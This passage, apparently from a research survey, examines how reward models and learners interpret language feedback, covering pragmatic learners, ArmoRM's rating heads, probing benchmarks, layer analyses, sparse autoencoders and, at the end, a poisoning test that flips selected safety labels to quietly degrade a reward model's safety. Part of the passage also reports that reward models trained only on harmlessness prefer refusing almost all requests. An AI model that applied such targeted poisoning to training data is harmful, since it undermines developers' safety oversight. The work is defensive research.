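The pragmatic learner adds two biases, based on the philosopher Paul Grice's principles that speakers say no more than they need to and stick to what is relevant. When a comment has neutral sentiment, the pragmatic learner assumes a sentiment of +15. After each update, it makes a second update with a sentiment of −30 for all the features the comment did not refer to. The researchers chose −30 by trying different values. Unlike a rational speech act model, this learner does not consider what else the teacher could have said.

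The second bias is based on the principle that speakers mention what is relevant. That principle implies that an unmentioned feature is probably unimportant, but the update treats it as bad. The mistake may matter little in this game, since a learner that wrongly treats an object as harmful can ignore it and lose only the points it would have earned.

### The network

The network converts each word of the comment into 30 numbers, which it learns during training, and averages them over the whole comment. It joins this average, *ē*, to the counts *n* of the objects the learner has just collected. A hidden layer of 128 units processes both, and a final linear layer outputs nine numbers, as many as there are combinations of three colours and three shapes:

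$$\hat{w}=W_2\,\max(0,\ W_1[\bar{e},n]+b_1)+b_2$$

The researchers trained the network to minimise the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's true rewards. Most games in the data had positive scores, which could have trained the network to rate whatever the learner collected as good. The researchers therefore discarded positive-scoring games until there were as many negative-scoring games as positive ones, which left 388 episodes from 98 teachers. They then rewrote every episode to fit each of the 36 reward functions, for example by replacing "pink" with "blue" in both the comment and the counts. This produced 13,968 examples from only 388 original episodes.

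The researchers divided the data into ten parts and trained the network ten times, each time using eight parts for training, one to decide when to stop training and one for the test. The teachers and reward functions in the test part did not appear in training, so the network could not succeed by memorising that pink is good or how one teacher writes.

The network received no labels for each comment's type or sentiment, but it did receive the counts that the theory uses to interpret evaluative comments, and the rewritten episodes taught it to treat colour names alike. It therefore had to learn how to combine some of the theory's variables, but did not have to discover them. It also received no information about the objects the learner had left behind. Because it could not work out what was in the top left corner, it could not have learned to interpret imperative comments as the theory does.

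### The scores

In a second experiment, 148 new participants each taught one of the three artificial learners. The researchers also replayed comments from the original human pairs to the learners. In a further test, each learner received comments drawn at random from many teachers and then played 100 new levels. All scores in the table are percentages of the highest possible score:

| Learner | Live teacher | Replayed comments | Many teachers, all comments | Evaluative only | Descriptive only | Imperative only |
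|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 34.7 | 30.6 | 40.5 | 38.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 |
| Pragmatic | 42.8 | 38.2 | 52.5 | 50.4 | 58.2 | 31.7 |
| Network | 35.0 | 25.3 | 47.6 | 54.3 | 53.2 | – |
| Human | 44.3 | – | – | – | – | – |

With live teachers, the pragmatic learner came close to human performance, and the network was level with the literal learner. The researchers estimated the differences between artificial learners with a regression that covered both live and replayed games:

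| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic minus literal | 7.8 | 2.7 to 12.9 |
| Network minus literal | −3.77 | −11.8 to 4.3 |
| Network minus pragmatic | −11.5 | −19.4 to −3.7 |

Sumers and colleagues conclude that the network learned to use most of the literal information in the comments, while the pragmatic learner's biases captured additional implied meanings. The evidence strongly supports the pragmatic learner's advantage, but the tie between the network and the literal learner is less informative because the confidence interval includes a deficit of almost 12 points.

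The hand-built learners also had two advantages that have little to do with how well the network understood a comment. They got their knowledge of English from VADER, the 685 labelled comments and the hand-written rules, while the network had to learn its vocabulary from the 388 episodes. They also had a better way of combining comments across episodes. The network estimated all nine rewards from each comment separately, and a simple update then took what amounts to a running average of the estimates for each feature. In the example above, "I think Yellow is bad" could not have changed how the network's earlier estimates divided the praise between pink squares and yellow circles. A fairer comparison would give every learner the same single comment and measure the error in its estimated weights.

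### How the network interprets comments

To see what the network had learned, the researchers gave it several comments about the same collection of objects and plotted the nine outputs. Comments that named a colour or shape changed the network's estimates for matching objects, regardless of what the learner had collected, while praise or criticism changed its estimates for the objects the learner had just collected. The theory predicts both patterns, which the network learned without labels marking comments as descriptive or evaluative.

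The second pattern is more interesting because the network can produce it only by making the effect of the comment depend on the counts. If the two effects were separate and added together, switching from praise to criticism would change the estimate for pink squares by the same amount whether the learner had collected five of them or none.

A hidden layer can do this with few units. Let *p* be 1 if the comment is praise and 0 otherwise, and let *n*ₖ be the number of objects of kind *k* that the learner collected, which is at most 5. A hidden unit could compute

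$$\max(0,\ n_k+5p-5)$$

This equals *n*ₖ after praise and 0 otherwise. A matching unit for criticism could feed into the output with a negative weight. Nine kinds of object would need 18 such units, and the network has 128. This is only one possible mechanism, but it shows what a researcher could look for.

The network's high score on evaluative comments, 54.3, may come partly from a shortcut rather than entirely from learning to interpret praise. The test comments came from the full set of games, in which learners scored 8.53 points on average, so the objects they had collected were usually good. A network that ignored the comment and raised its estimates for those objects would often be right. The researchers' plots for criticism and their decision to balance the training games are evidence against a pure shortcut. Testing the same network with the comments removed would show how much the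 counts alone contribute.

The network also failed to correctly interpret descriptions with negative sentiment, such as a statement that a colour is bad, which were rare in the data. The theory handles these the same way as positive descriptions, with the sign of the sentiment reversed.

### No measurements of the hidden layer

In one version of the paper, Sumers and colleagues write of the network that they "probe its representations" and show that it learns to distinguish the three kinds of comment. In another version, they write only that it learns to interpret them. The abstract still refers to "representations similar to our models". But the published analysis consists of the network's outputs for selected comments, and the paper has no appendix with measurements of the hidden layer.

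The match is therefore evidence of the first grade, meaning that it shows the theory fits the network's outputs. It is stronger evidence than a match between overall scores, because the researchers varied the comment and saw which estimates changed. But they show only one collection of objects and a handful of comments, and do not report how often the pattern holds across the test set.

The hidden layer would be easy to examine by current standards, since it has only 128 units and is the only nonlinear step. The kind of comment would be a poor target for a probe, which could identify it from the vocabulary alone. A better target would be the sentiment multiplied by the count of each object, because neither input contains that product. A researcher could compare the probe's results with those from an untrained copy of the network, then swap between two episodes the part of the hidden state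 that represents the product. If the network follows the theory, the same praise should then raise its estimates for the objects collected in the other episode.

### Too little data, or the wrong kind of network

The network averages over words, which discards their order. "Pink is good, blue is bad" and "blue is good, pink is bad" have the same average, so the network will give the same output for both regardless of training. Its failure on such pairs would not show that larger networks lack the theory's variables.

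However, word order does not explain a failure on "yellow is bad", because the comment names only one colour and a hidden layer can learn that "yellow" and "bad" together mean that yellow objects have low value. A lack of examples is a more likely reason. If descriptions were as common in the 388 training episodes as in the full set, about 130 episodes would have contained one, and only a few of those would have been negative. Rewriting the episodes changed the names of the colours but added no new ways to say that something is bad. Sumers and colleagues also think more data would help the network.

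The few negative descriptions also used words that more often served another purpose. Teachers use "bad" to criticise what the learner did, and they usually name a colour because it is good. A network trained on such data might interpret "yellow is bad" as a recommendation of yellow combined with a criticism of the last collection. It would then have learned something like the pragmatic learner's first bias, the assumption that a mention is positive, and applied it too widely.

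The scores for descriptive comments are consistent with this. The network scored 53.2, about 70% of the way from the literal learner's 40.6 to the pragmatic learner's 58.2. This counts against the conclusion, drawn mainly from games with individual teachers, that the network learned only literal meanings. A simple test would be to give it the words "pink circles" without any sentiment and see whether its estimate for pink circles rises.

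Testing for the second bias is harder because each colour had a different role in the reward function. If the network is told that pink is good and lowers its estimate for blue, it may have inferred that the teacher would have mentioned blue if blue were good too. But a network that has learned how the game assigns rewards would also lower its estimate, without any reasoning about the teacher, because only one colour can have the best role. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers would need games in which several colours can be equally good.

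### Later work with larger networks

Lin and colleagues tested a stronger language model in their flight-booking game. They used BERT, a pretrained network that takes word order into account. Two versions of their system inferred preferences directly from a comment. Another worked backwards from their model of how a speaker chooses words. The researchers measured how often the inferred preferences picked the best of three flights in new sets:

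| Method | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Direct, normalised over preferences | 53.6% |
| Direct, trained to predict preferences | 52.7% |
| Speaker model, descriptions of preferences only | 57.8% |
| Speaker model, also using the flight the comment refers to | 59.1% |

The third row is the fairest comparison with the direct versions, because the fourth uses extra information. The speaker model still has an advantage of 4 to 5 points, so an explicit theory of the speaker still helped after a pretrained language model replaced averaged words. But all the versions learned from a few thousand comments at most, and the result may not hold for a network trained on far more. The comparison also measures only accuracy, so it does not show what BERT's hidden states represent.

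Lin and colleagues also noticed that people tended to mention the features they felt most strongly about. This supports the idea behind the pragmatic learner's second bias, that silence about a feature is informative. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a milder version of that idea into the training data. They asked people which of two mushrooms they preferred and which features mattered, then assumed that the other features were irrelevant to that choice. If someone prefers a mushroom with features (0, 1) to one with (10, 2) and says that only the first feature matters, the researchers swap the two mushrooms' values for the second feature and add the new pair, (0, 2) and (10, 1), with the same preference. With five irrelevant features, one answer can produce up to 31 extra pairs.

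Reward models trained on these pairs and on people's preferences about individual features needed fewer comparisons to learn accurate rewards than models trained on ordinary choices. The advantage was largest when only one of the six features mattered. A similar experiment with real descriptions of flight preferences also showed an improvement. But the researchers supplied the inference themselves, and their reward models were linear networks with no hidden layer to probe. The study shows that the inference is useful, but not whether a network would learn it unaided.

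A fixed rule about unmentioned features can also mislead. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022) replaces such rules with a listener who works backwards from a model of the speaker. In its simulations, a listener who overestimated how far ahead the speaker was planning generalised too much and did worse than a literal listener. The pragmatic learner's −30 update carries a similar risk, since a teacher talking only about the objects in one corner may leave out features that matter elsewhere.

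*Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024) applies language feedback to more complex tasks. Its network places a robot's movements and people's comments about them in a shared space of hidden states, then uses that space to learn rewards. People rated the results 23.9% higher on average than those of a method that learned from choices alone. The shared space would be a natural place to look for the theory's distinction between comments about a movement and comments about a feature.

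Newer methods may remove the need for such a probe or make it harder to define. According to *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), language models can turn a verbal description into a reward function in code. A person can read the variables in that code, although the comment is still interpreted inside the language model that wrote it. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) trains models directly on comments, on the grounds that turning mixed feedback into a single number can be arbitrary. The same objection applies to the theory in the shape game, which gives each piece of a comment one sentiment score. A teacher who writes "nice idea but wrong corner" approves of the idea but not the corner, and a probe for a single sentiment would miss that difference.

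## Quality labels inside language-model reward models

The theory behind the shape game came from research on teaching, but for the much larger reward models that train chat assistants, the theory usually comes from the developers. They assume that the quality of an answer divides into parts such as helpfulness, honesty and safety, and ask people or language models to rate each part. This theory is looser than those of cognitive science because it lists variables without explaining how a person arrives at them. But each rating is a number, so researchers can train a probe to predict it.

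### ArmoRM's 19 heads

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built the developers' theory into a reward model. ArmoRM has 19 heads, each of which predicts a different rating:

| Source of the ratings | What the heads predict |
|---|---|
| HelpSteer | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
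| UltraFeedback | Overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
| CodeUltraFeedback | Complexity, style, explanation, instruction following, readability |
| BeaverTails | Whether the answer is safe |
| Prometheus, Capybara and OpenOrca | One overall mark each |

Two hundred people in the United States supplied the ratings in HelpSteer, while GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, supplied those in UltraFeedback. The researchers kept the helpfulness ratings from the two datasets separate because the people and GPT-4 had followed different instructions.

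The 19 heads sit on top of a Llama-3 reward model with 8 billion parameters, which had already been trained on preference pairs. That model was frozen, and the heads were fitted to its last hidden state by linear regression. Each head is therefore a linear probe, and the layers beneath were not trained on the 19 ratings.

Most of the predicted ratings rose with verbosity, so the researchers subtracted some of the verbosity score from each:

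$$r'_i = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbosity}}$$

They chose each λ so that the adjusted rating had no rank correlation with predicted verbosity on a reference dataset. A small network, called the gate, then takes the hidden state at the end of the prompt and outputs 19 weights that are never negative and add up to 1. The final score is

$$R(x,y)=\sum_i g_i(x)\,r'_i(x,y)$$

Suppose only helpfulness and safety matter, with λ = 0.4 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, and the prompt asks how to break into a car. A detailed answer gets 0.8 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety and 0.5 for verbosity, so its adjusted ratings are 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety. A refusal gets 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1, so its adjusted ratings are 0.16 and 0.88. If the gate gives safety a weight of 0.8, the refusal scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.28. If it gives safety a weight of 0.1, the detailed answer scores higher, at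 0.56 to 0.23.

The gate's weights depend only on the prompt, so they are the same for every answer to it. For any one prompt, ArmoRM therefore works like an ordinary reward model with a single head:

$$w(x)=\sum_i g_i(x)\left(w_i-\lambda_i w_{\text{verbosity}}\right)$$

On RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the reward model it was built from. The gains were largest on reasoning and difficult chat questions. Both models had identical layers beneath their heads, so the hidden state must already have contained information that the original head did not use well.

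This result concerns the combined score, so it does not show that each head measures the quality it is named after. A head labelled "honesty" could track confident phrasing, and the gate would still give it weight if such phrasing helped predict people's choices.

### Probing for six qualities

Researchers can fit similar heads to any reward model whose hidden states they can record. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this method with MRMBench, a benchmark of six probing tasks. The harmlessness labels come from a dataset of harmful and harmless answers, and the labels for the other five tasks come from HelpSteer. For each task, the researchers froze the reward model and trained a linear classifier on its hidden state at the end of the answer. They used about 10,000 to 15,000 examples for training and about 1,000 for testing. The benchmark's easy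 version has two labels per task, such as harmful and harmless, and its hard version has three.

The table gives accuracy on the easy version for a baseline built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for GPM, a reward model built on the same language model, and for a smaller reward model, RM-Gemma-2B:

| Task | Baseline | GPM | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 80.4% | 90.9% | 54.5% |
| Helpfulness | 66.3% | 71.1% | 71.7% |
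| Correctness | 69.4% | 72.6% | 74.5% |
| Coherence | 67.0% | 69.9% | 72.5% |
| Complexity | 89.1% | 91.1% | 90.9% |
| Verbosity | 79.1% | 82.2% | 82.2% |

Huo and colleagues conclude that reward models capture human preferences in their hidden states, though no model does well on every dimension. They say their baselines also had preference training, so the gains in the second column do not isolate its effect.

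The last column suggests a more serious problem, which is that some probes may give every answer the same label. RM-Gemma-2B scored 54.5% for harmlessness on the easy version and 45.5% on the hard one. These scores add up to exactly 100%, as they would if the probe labelled every answer harmful on the easy version and harmless on the hard one. Its other scores may also come from always giving the most common label. Four more reward models, from several base models, also scored exactly 90.9% for complexity. If 90.9% of the test answers are labelled "basic", these probes may not have detected complexity at all.

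On that reading, GPM is slightly less accurate than constant guessing for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and clearly more accurate only for harmlessness. A probe can still contain some information when its accuracy is this low, so a measure that weights each label equally would be more informative.

Huo and colleagues also tested whether probe accuracy predicts how useful a reward model is in training. They made ten reward models from two base models and five amounts of preference data, from 50,000 to 400,000 pairs, and used each to train a copy of the same policy. For every dimension, accuracy on the hard version correlated above 0.8 with how often judges preferred the trained policy's answers to the original's. But more data and a larger base model could improve both the probe score and the policy without one causing the other. Separating these explanations would require reward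 models with different probe scores but the same base model and amount of data. Even so, a developer comparing similar reward models could use probe accuracy as a first test that takes little compute.

Their second method, inference-time probing, is meant to show which qualities a reward model relies on for a particular answer. They used a clustering algorithm to find a typical hidden state, or centroid, for each label, then measured the distance from a new answer's hidden state to each centroid. They interpret a short distance to the harmlessness centroids as a sign that the score depends on harmlessness. For example, a request for help making a pipe bomb was close to these centroids. But the distance doesn't show how the reward head uses the hidden state.

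The distances were useful in training. Discarding answers that were far from every centroid gave the policy a win rate of 62.5%, compared with 57.3% for ordinary training and 54.3% for discarding the same number at random, so training on fewer answers does not by itself explain the gain. However, the method may simply have removed unfamiliar answers, on which any reward model is unreliable. Repeating the experiment with centroids for arbitrary groups of the same examples would test this.

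Some answers were far from all the centroids, perhaps because their scores depended on qualities that nobody had labelled. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ARGO, a method that avoids choosing labels in advance by using reinforcement learning to turn a reward model into a readable rubric.

### Where the score takes shape

Nadaf's *reward-lens* library examines how a reward model builds up its score from layer to layer. Each layer adds something to the hidden state, so a researcher can apply the reward head early, before the later layers have run. For a preferred answer *p* and a rejected answer *q*, the gap at layer ℓ is

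$$\Delta^{(\ell)}=w^{\top}\left(h^{(\ell)}_p-h^{(\ell)}_q\right)$$

Nadaf recorded how far through the network this gap first reached half its final size. The results below cover 200 pairs for each dimension except verbosity, which had 95. A depth of 0.90 means nine tenths of the way through the 32 layers, and the figures after ± are standard deviations:

| Dimension | Skywork depth | Skywork final gap | ArmoRM depth | ArmoRM final gap |
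|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 9.4 | 0.78 ± 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Helpfulness | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 6.4 | 0.73 ± 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 5.2 | 0.68 ± 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Correctness | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 4.5 | 0.64 ± 0.34 | 0.02 |

In Skywork, the preference appears late for every dimension. Nadaf attributes the earlier and more variable depths in ArmoRM to its many objectives and its gate. But the developers fitted the heads to a frozen network, so the 19 objectives cannot have changed how its layers work. ArmoRM's depths also follow the order of its final gaps exactly. Small fluctuations in early layers can easily reach half of a tiny final gap, so some of the early depths may be noise.

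The choice of direction could also matter. ArmoRM has no single reward head, so by default the library averages ArmoRM's 19 weight vectors. This average generally differs from the *w*(*x*) that the gate produces for a prompt. In either model, an early layer with a small gap may still encode the relevant information along a different direction, which a probe trained at that layer could find.

Nadaf also tested whether the same components contribute to different dimensions. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. For each dimension, he listed the ten blocks that contributed most to the score. He measured the overlap between two lists as the number of blocks on both divided by the number on at least one. The overlap was 0.82 to 1.00 in Skywork, where any two lists shared at least nine blocks,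 and 0.43 to 0.67 in ArmoRM, where they shared six to eight. The last feed-forward block was among the top ten for at least 192 of the 200 pairs in every case he reports.

As the first section reported, a block's apparent contribution did not predict the effect of swapping its activity between the two answers. The average rank correlations given there conceal considerable variation between the pairs, one for each dimension:

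| Pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |

For Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last feed-forward block had the largest apparent contribution, at 5.60 points, while swapping the first block had the largest effect, at 30.31 points. Nadaf attributes the difference to redundancy, arguing that parallel routes compensate for changes to a late block but nothing can repair damage to an early one.

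Redundancy cannot explain the result for the last block, because no later block can compensate. The last block's output goes straight into the hidden state that the reward head uses. Apart from a final rescaling step, swapping that output should change the score by the difference between the block's contributions to the two answers' scores. The swap would have little effect if the 5.60 points were shared by both answers, or if the answers had different lengths and the swap missed the final token.

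The 30.31-point effect is also suspiciously large, at almost five times the average gap between preferred and rejected answers on helpfulness. The first block's activity depends heavily on the exact words, which differ between the two answers, so swapping that activity may create an unnatural hidden state. The experiment would then have measured disruption instead of the block's role in the preference. A better test would use two answers of the same length that differ in a single word.

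### What the concept directions add

Nadaf tested six concept directions of the kind described in the first section. He measured the cosine of the angle between each direction and the reward head, and the slope, meaning how fast the score changed as he added the direction in amounts from −2 to +2. The ratios in this table are the slopes divided by the cosines:

| Concept | Skywork cosine | Skywork slope | Ratio | ArmoRM cosine | ArmoRM slope | Ratio |
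|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 | 0.074 | 0.0034 | 0.05 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 | −0.052 | −0.0032 | 0.06 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 | 0.080 | 0.0079 | 0.10 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 | 0.047 | 0.0040 | 0.09 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 | 0.062 | 0.0063 | 0.10 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 | 0.080 | 0.0063 | 0.08 |

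Nadaf takes the almost perfectly straight lines on Skywork as a strong sign that the network represents the concepts as linear directions. Whether it is depends on the layer at which he added them. For a direction *v* added to the final hidden state, the slope is

$$w^{\top}v=\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert\cos\theta$$

If all the directions have the same length, dividing the slope by the cosine gives the same number for each one. Any direction, even a random one, would then produce a straight line, and the experiment would provide no information beyond the cosine except a constant scaling factor. Skywork's ratios vary by less than 5%, as expected if the directions were added at or near the final hidden state. The rescaling step before the head could account for the small differences.

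The constant ratio does not prove this, because the slopes and cosines could also rise and fall together if the directions entered earlier but were largely versions of one common direction. A researcher could distinguish the two cases by adding the directions at several layers or by testing random directions chosen to have the same cosines. A straight line from an early layer would be more informative, because the arithmetic would not guarantee one.

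The labels may partly share a common direction. Confidence and hedging are near opposites, yet adding either direction raises Skywork's score by a similar amount, perhaps because both partly encode something else, such as fluent writing. Adding the agreement, verbosity or confidence direction raises the score, whereas Skywork penalised flattery, length and confidence in Nadaf's tests with whole answers. Those tests used only two or three pairs each. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues measured biases systematically in five strong reward models in *One Bias After Another* and found persistent problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence.

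The two reward models respond similarly to the helpfulness direction relative to the scale of their scores. ArmoRM's slopes are about a hundredth of Skywork's because its scores are smaller by about the same factor. Adding one unit of the direction moves Skywork's score by 13% of its average helpfulness gap and ArmoRM's by 10%. ArmoRM's ratios vary more, which is unsurprising because the cosine uses the average head while the score depends on the gate's weights for the prompt.

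### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Training separate models on separate values gives a more direct view of whether a reward model keeps them apart. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, used HH-RLHF, a preference dataset with one part about helpfulness and another about harmlessness. They trained 54 small reward models: six base models, each trained on one part, the other or both, from three random starting points. The table shows how often each kind preferred the correct answer on XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with safe ones that merely sound dangerous:

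| Correct behaviour | Harmless only | Helpful only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 98.7% | 11.5% | 86.1% |
| Answer | 5.8% | 91.4% | 63.9% |

The harmless-only models nearly always preferred refusals, and the helpful-only models usually preferred answers. Neither did much better than chance overall, so "harmlessness" in the first column is little more than a preference for refusing. The models trained on both parts distinguished the two kinds of request much better. But on many other tasks they did worse than the better of the specialised models, which Tanwar and Atanasova attribute to interference between the two objectives.

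To find the cause, the researchers identified the 10% of neurons (individual units in the network) with the highest average activity for each objective. The helpful-only and harmless-only models shared about half of the combined set, compared with 30% for neurons chosen at random from the same layers. The researchers then set groups of neurons to zero in the models trained on both parts. Zeroing the shared neurons lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks, while zeroing the neurons specific to one objective lowered it by at most 1.2 points. The shared group is larger, but probably not by enough to explain the difference.

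Removing neurons from the specialised models gave only weak evidence that each set of neurons also suppresses the opposite value. Removing the harmless-only model's most active neurons raised its accuracy on requests it should answer from 5.8% to 32.8%, but lowered its accuracy on requests it should refuse from 98.7% to 71.2%. Both moved towards 50%, as they would if the procedure had merely added noise to the scores.

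In the more informative swapping experiment, the researchers copied the shared neurons' activity from each specialised model into the model trained on both parts, and checked whether the two copies changed its behaviour in the same direction. They scored agreement as +1 and opposition as −1. On harmlessness tasks the average was −0.50, compared with +0.38 for random neurons, so the two copies usually had opposite effects. On helpfulness tasks it was only −0.04, compared with +0.09 for random neurons. The same neurons can evidently carry conflicting information about refusals, but the evidence for a wider conflict between the two values is weak.

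### Two readings of correlated labels

When two heads with different labels give similar scores, the reward model may have merged two values that people keep apart. Alternatively, people's judgements of the two qualities may go together, and the model may be predicting them correctly. The ratings themselves are the place to start. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, report how strongly annotators' other ratings correlated with helpfulness in the original HelpSteer, which ArmoRM learned from, and in its successor:

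| Rating | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

A reward model would fit these data well if it gave almost the same scores for correctness and helpfulness, but not if it gave almost the same scores for verbosity and helpfulness.

Ratings of correctness and helpfulness can be correlated for two reasons. The qualities themselves are linked, because a wrong answer is usually unhelpful. An annotator who likes an answer may also rate all its qualities too generously. Psychologists call this the halo effect, which *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) defines, following earlier work, as "the influence of a global evaluation on evaluations of individual attributes".

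In HelpSteer2, ratings of correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.94. Pairs of annotators agreed at about 0.79 on both qualities, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. If the two qualities were perfectly correlated, and each rating averaged three annotators with independent errors, the expected correlation would be about 0.92. The observed correlation is slightly higher, which suggests that annotators' errors on the two ratings tend to go together.

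Language models used as annotators may distinguish less between qualities of a text than people do. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) reports that when GPT-4 rated several qualities together, its scores correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for people. Five of ArmoRM's heads were trained on GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback. If those ratings are also highly correlated, they gave the truthfulness and honesty heads little signal for distinguishing the two qualities.

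A high correlation does not prove a halo effect, though. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, found correlations of 0.48 to 0.79 between the qualities that language models rated, mostly because good essays are good in several ways. After a correction for this, the average was 0.264. The correction is also unstable, giving values of 0.00 to 0.26 for human markers in one version and 0.36 to 0.59 for the same markers in another.

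The heads' predictions can also correlate more strongly with each other than the ratings they were trained on, even when the network correctly predicts what the qualities have in common. Suppose each of two ratings is the sum of a shared part and a separate part, and all three parts are independent with a variance of 1. The ratings then have a correlation of 0.5. If the heads predict all of the shared part but only a quarter of the variance in each separate part, their predictions have a correlation of 1/1.25 = 0.8. The network may have failed to learn the remaining variance, or that variance may be noise that no network could predict.

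Comparing the heads' weight vectors does not settle the matter either. With *C* for the covariance matrix of the hidden states, the correlation between two heads' scores is

$$\rho_{ij}=\frac{w_i^{\top}Cw_j}{\sqrt{(w_i^{\top}Cw_i)(w_j^{\top}Cw_j)}}$$

If two entries of the hidden state have equal variances and a correlation of 0.9, heads with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, but their scores have a correlation of 0.9. The correlation between scores therefore depends on both the heads and the answers the researcher tests, because the answers determine *C*.

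The human ratings of correctness and helpfulness support the second reading, though some of their agreement may be due to a halo effect. Helpfulness and harmlessness are a different case, because Tanwar and Atanasova's specialised models disagreed sharply about when to refuse. A reward model that gave these two qualities the same score on requests that might warrant refusal would be merging values that its training data separate.

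A decisive test needs answers that score high on one quality and low on another, such as a correct explanation of the wrong topic or clear instructions for something dangerous. A different group of people should rate each quality, so that an annotator's opinion of one cannot affect the rating of another. If each head's scores track the ratings of its own quality on these answers, the model distinguishes the qualities, even if the heads' scores are highly correlated in ordinary conversations.

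## Features found in reward models without labels

The probes described so far can find only qualities that somebody has already thought of. Researchers can instead let an algorithm find features in a network, then ask what they mean and whether any theory describes them.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, argue for this order because people's judgements contain quirks that nobody would think to test. They looked for features in the differences between paired answers in seven preference datasets, then checked which features predicted people's choices. On average, four features were active per pair, yet these captured 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over chance. Some results would have been hard to guess. For example, in the Community Alignment dataset, emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's predicted chance of winning by 34 percentage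 points.

Some annotators in that dataset had explained their choices in writing, which the method never used. A language model judged that 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33.3% for random inactive features. But the features came from a general text-embedding model, so they describe the data. Finding out what a reward model has learned requires the same kind of search in its hidden states.

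### From hidden states to features

The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state *h* as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. It calculates an activity *f* for every feature, then rebuilds the hidden state from the active ones:

$$f=\max(0,\ W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat{h}=\sum_i f_i d_i+b_d$$

Here *d*ᵢ is the direction for feature *i*, usually scaled to length 1. Training minimises

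$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first part penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises activity, which keeps most features at zero. A common variant called TopK drops the second penalty and keeps only the *k* largest activities. Neither version needs labels.

The penalty can remove weak variables altogether. If a hidden state contains a single direction with strength *a*, the loss is (*a* − *f*)² + λ*f*, which is lowest at *f* = *a* − λ/2, or at zero if that value is negative. With λ = 1, a strength of 2 gives an activity of 1.5, and a strength of 0.4 gives zero.

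If the autoencoder reads the final hidden state, each feature's effect on the score follows from its alignment with the reward head:

$$r\approx\sum_i f_i\,(w^{\top}d_i)+w^{\top}b_d+b$$

In the three-number reward model from the first section, *w* = (0.8, 0.5, 0). A feature with direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) has an alignment of 0.88, so an activity of 2 adds 1.76 points. The formula leaves out the reconstruction error, which contributes *w*ᵀ(*h* − *ĥ*). A small error can therefore change the reward substantially if it lies along *w*.

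### Safety features in SAFER

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety-related preference pairs. They then trained a TopK autoencoder with 16,384 features, 64 of them active at a time, on hidden states from three quarters of the way through each network. They trained it first on general web text, then on the last token of each sentence in the safety data.

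To find features related to safety, they added up each feature's activity over all the preferred answers (*h*⁺) and all the rejected ones (*h*⁻), and calculated

$$s_i=\frac{h_i^+-h_i^-}{h_i^++h_i^-+C}$$

The constant *C*, the average of *h*⁺ + *h*⁻ across features, stops rare features from getting extreme scores. With *C* = 100, totals of 300 and 100 give a score of 0.4, while totals of 3 and 0 give 0.03. GPT-4o then rated the top-scoring features from 1 to 5 for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept 32 features rated 5. When GPT-4o and human raters both rated 500 random features, they gave the same rating more than 80% of the time and never differed by more than two points.

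The researchers used these features to rank the preference pairs by how strongly each one favoured safe behaviour. In the poisoning test, they reversed the labels of the highest-ranked pairs and trained new reward models. The table shows accuracy on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench after they reversed 5% of the labels:

| Pairs reversed | 1B safety | 1B chat | 3B safety | 3B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
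| None | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| Random | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| Chosen by reward gap | 77.7 | 57.5 | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| Chosen by SAFER features | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

Reversing labels damaged safety without damaging chat only when the SAFER features were used to choose which labels to reverse. Reversing 0.5% of the labels this way, or about 510 pairs, lowered the safety score to 83.1 in the smaller model and 86.9 in the larger one.

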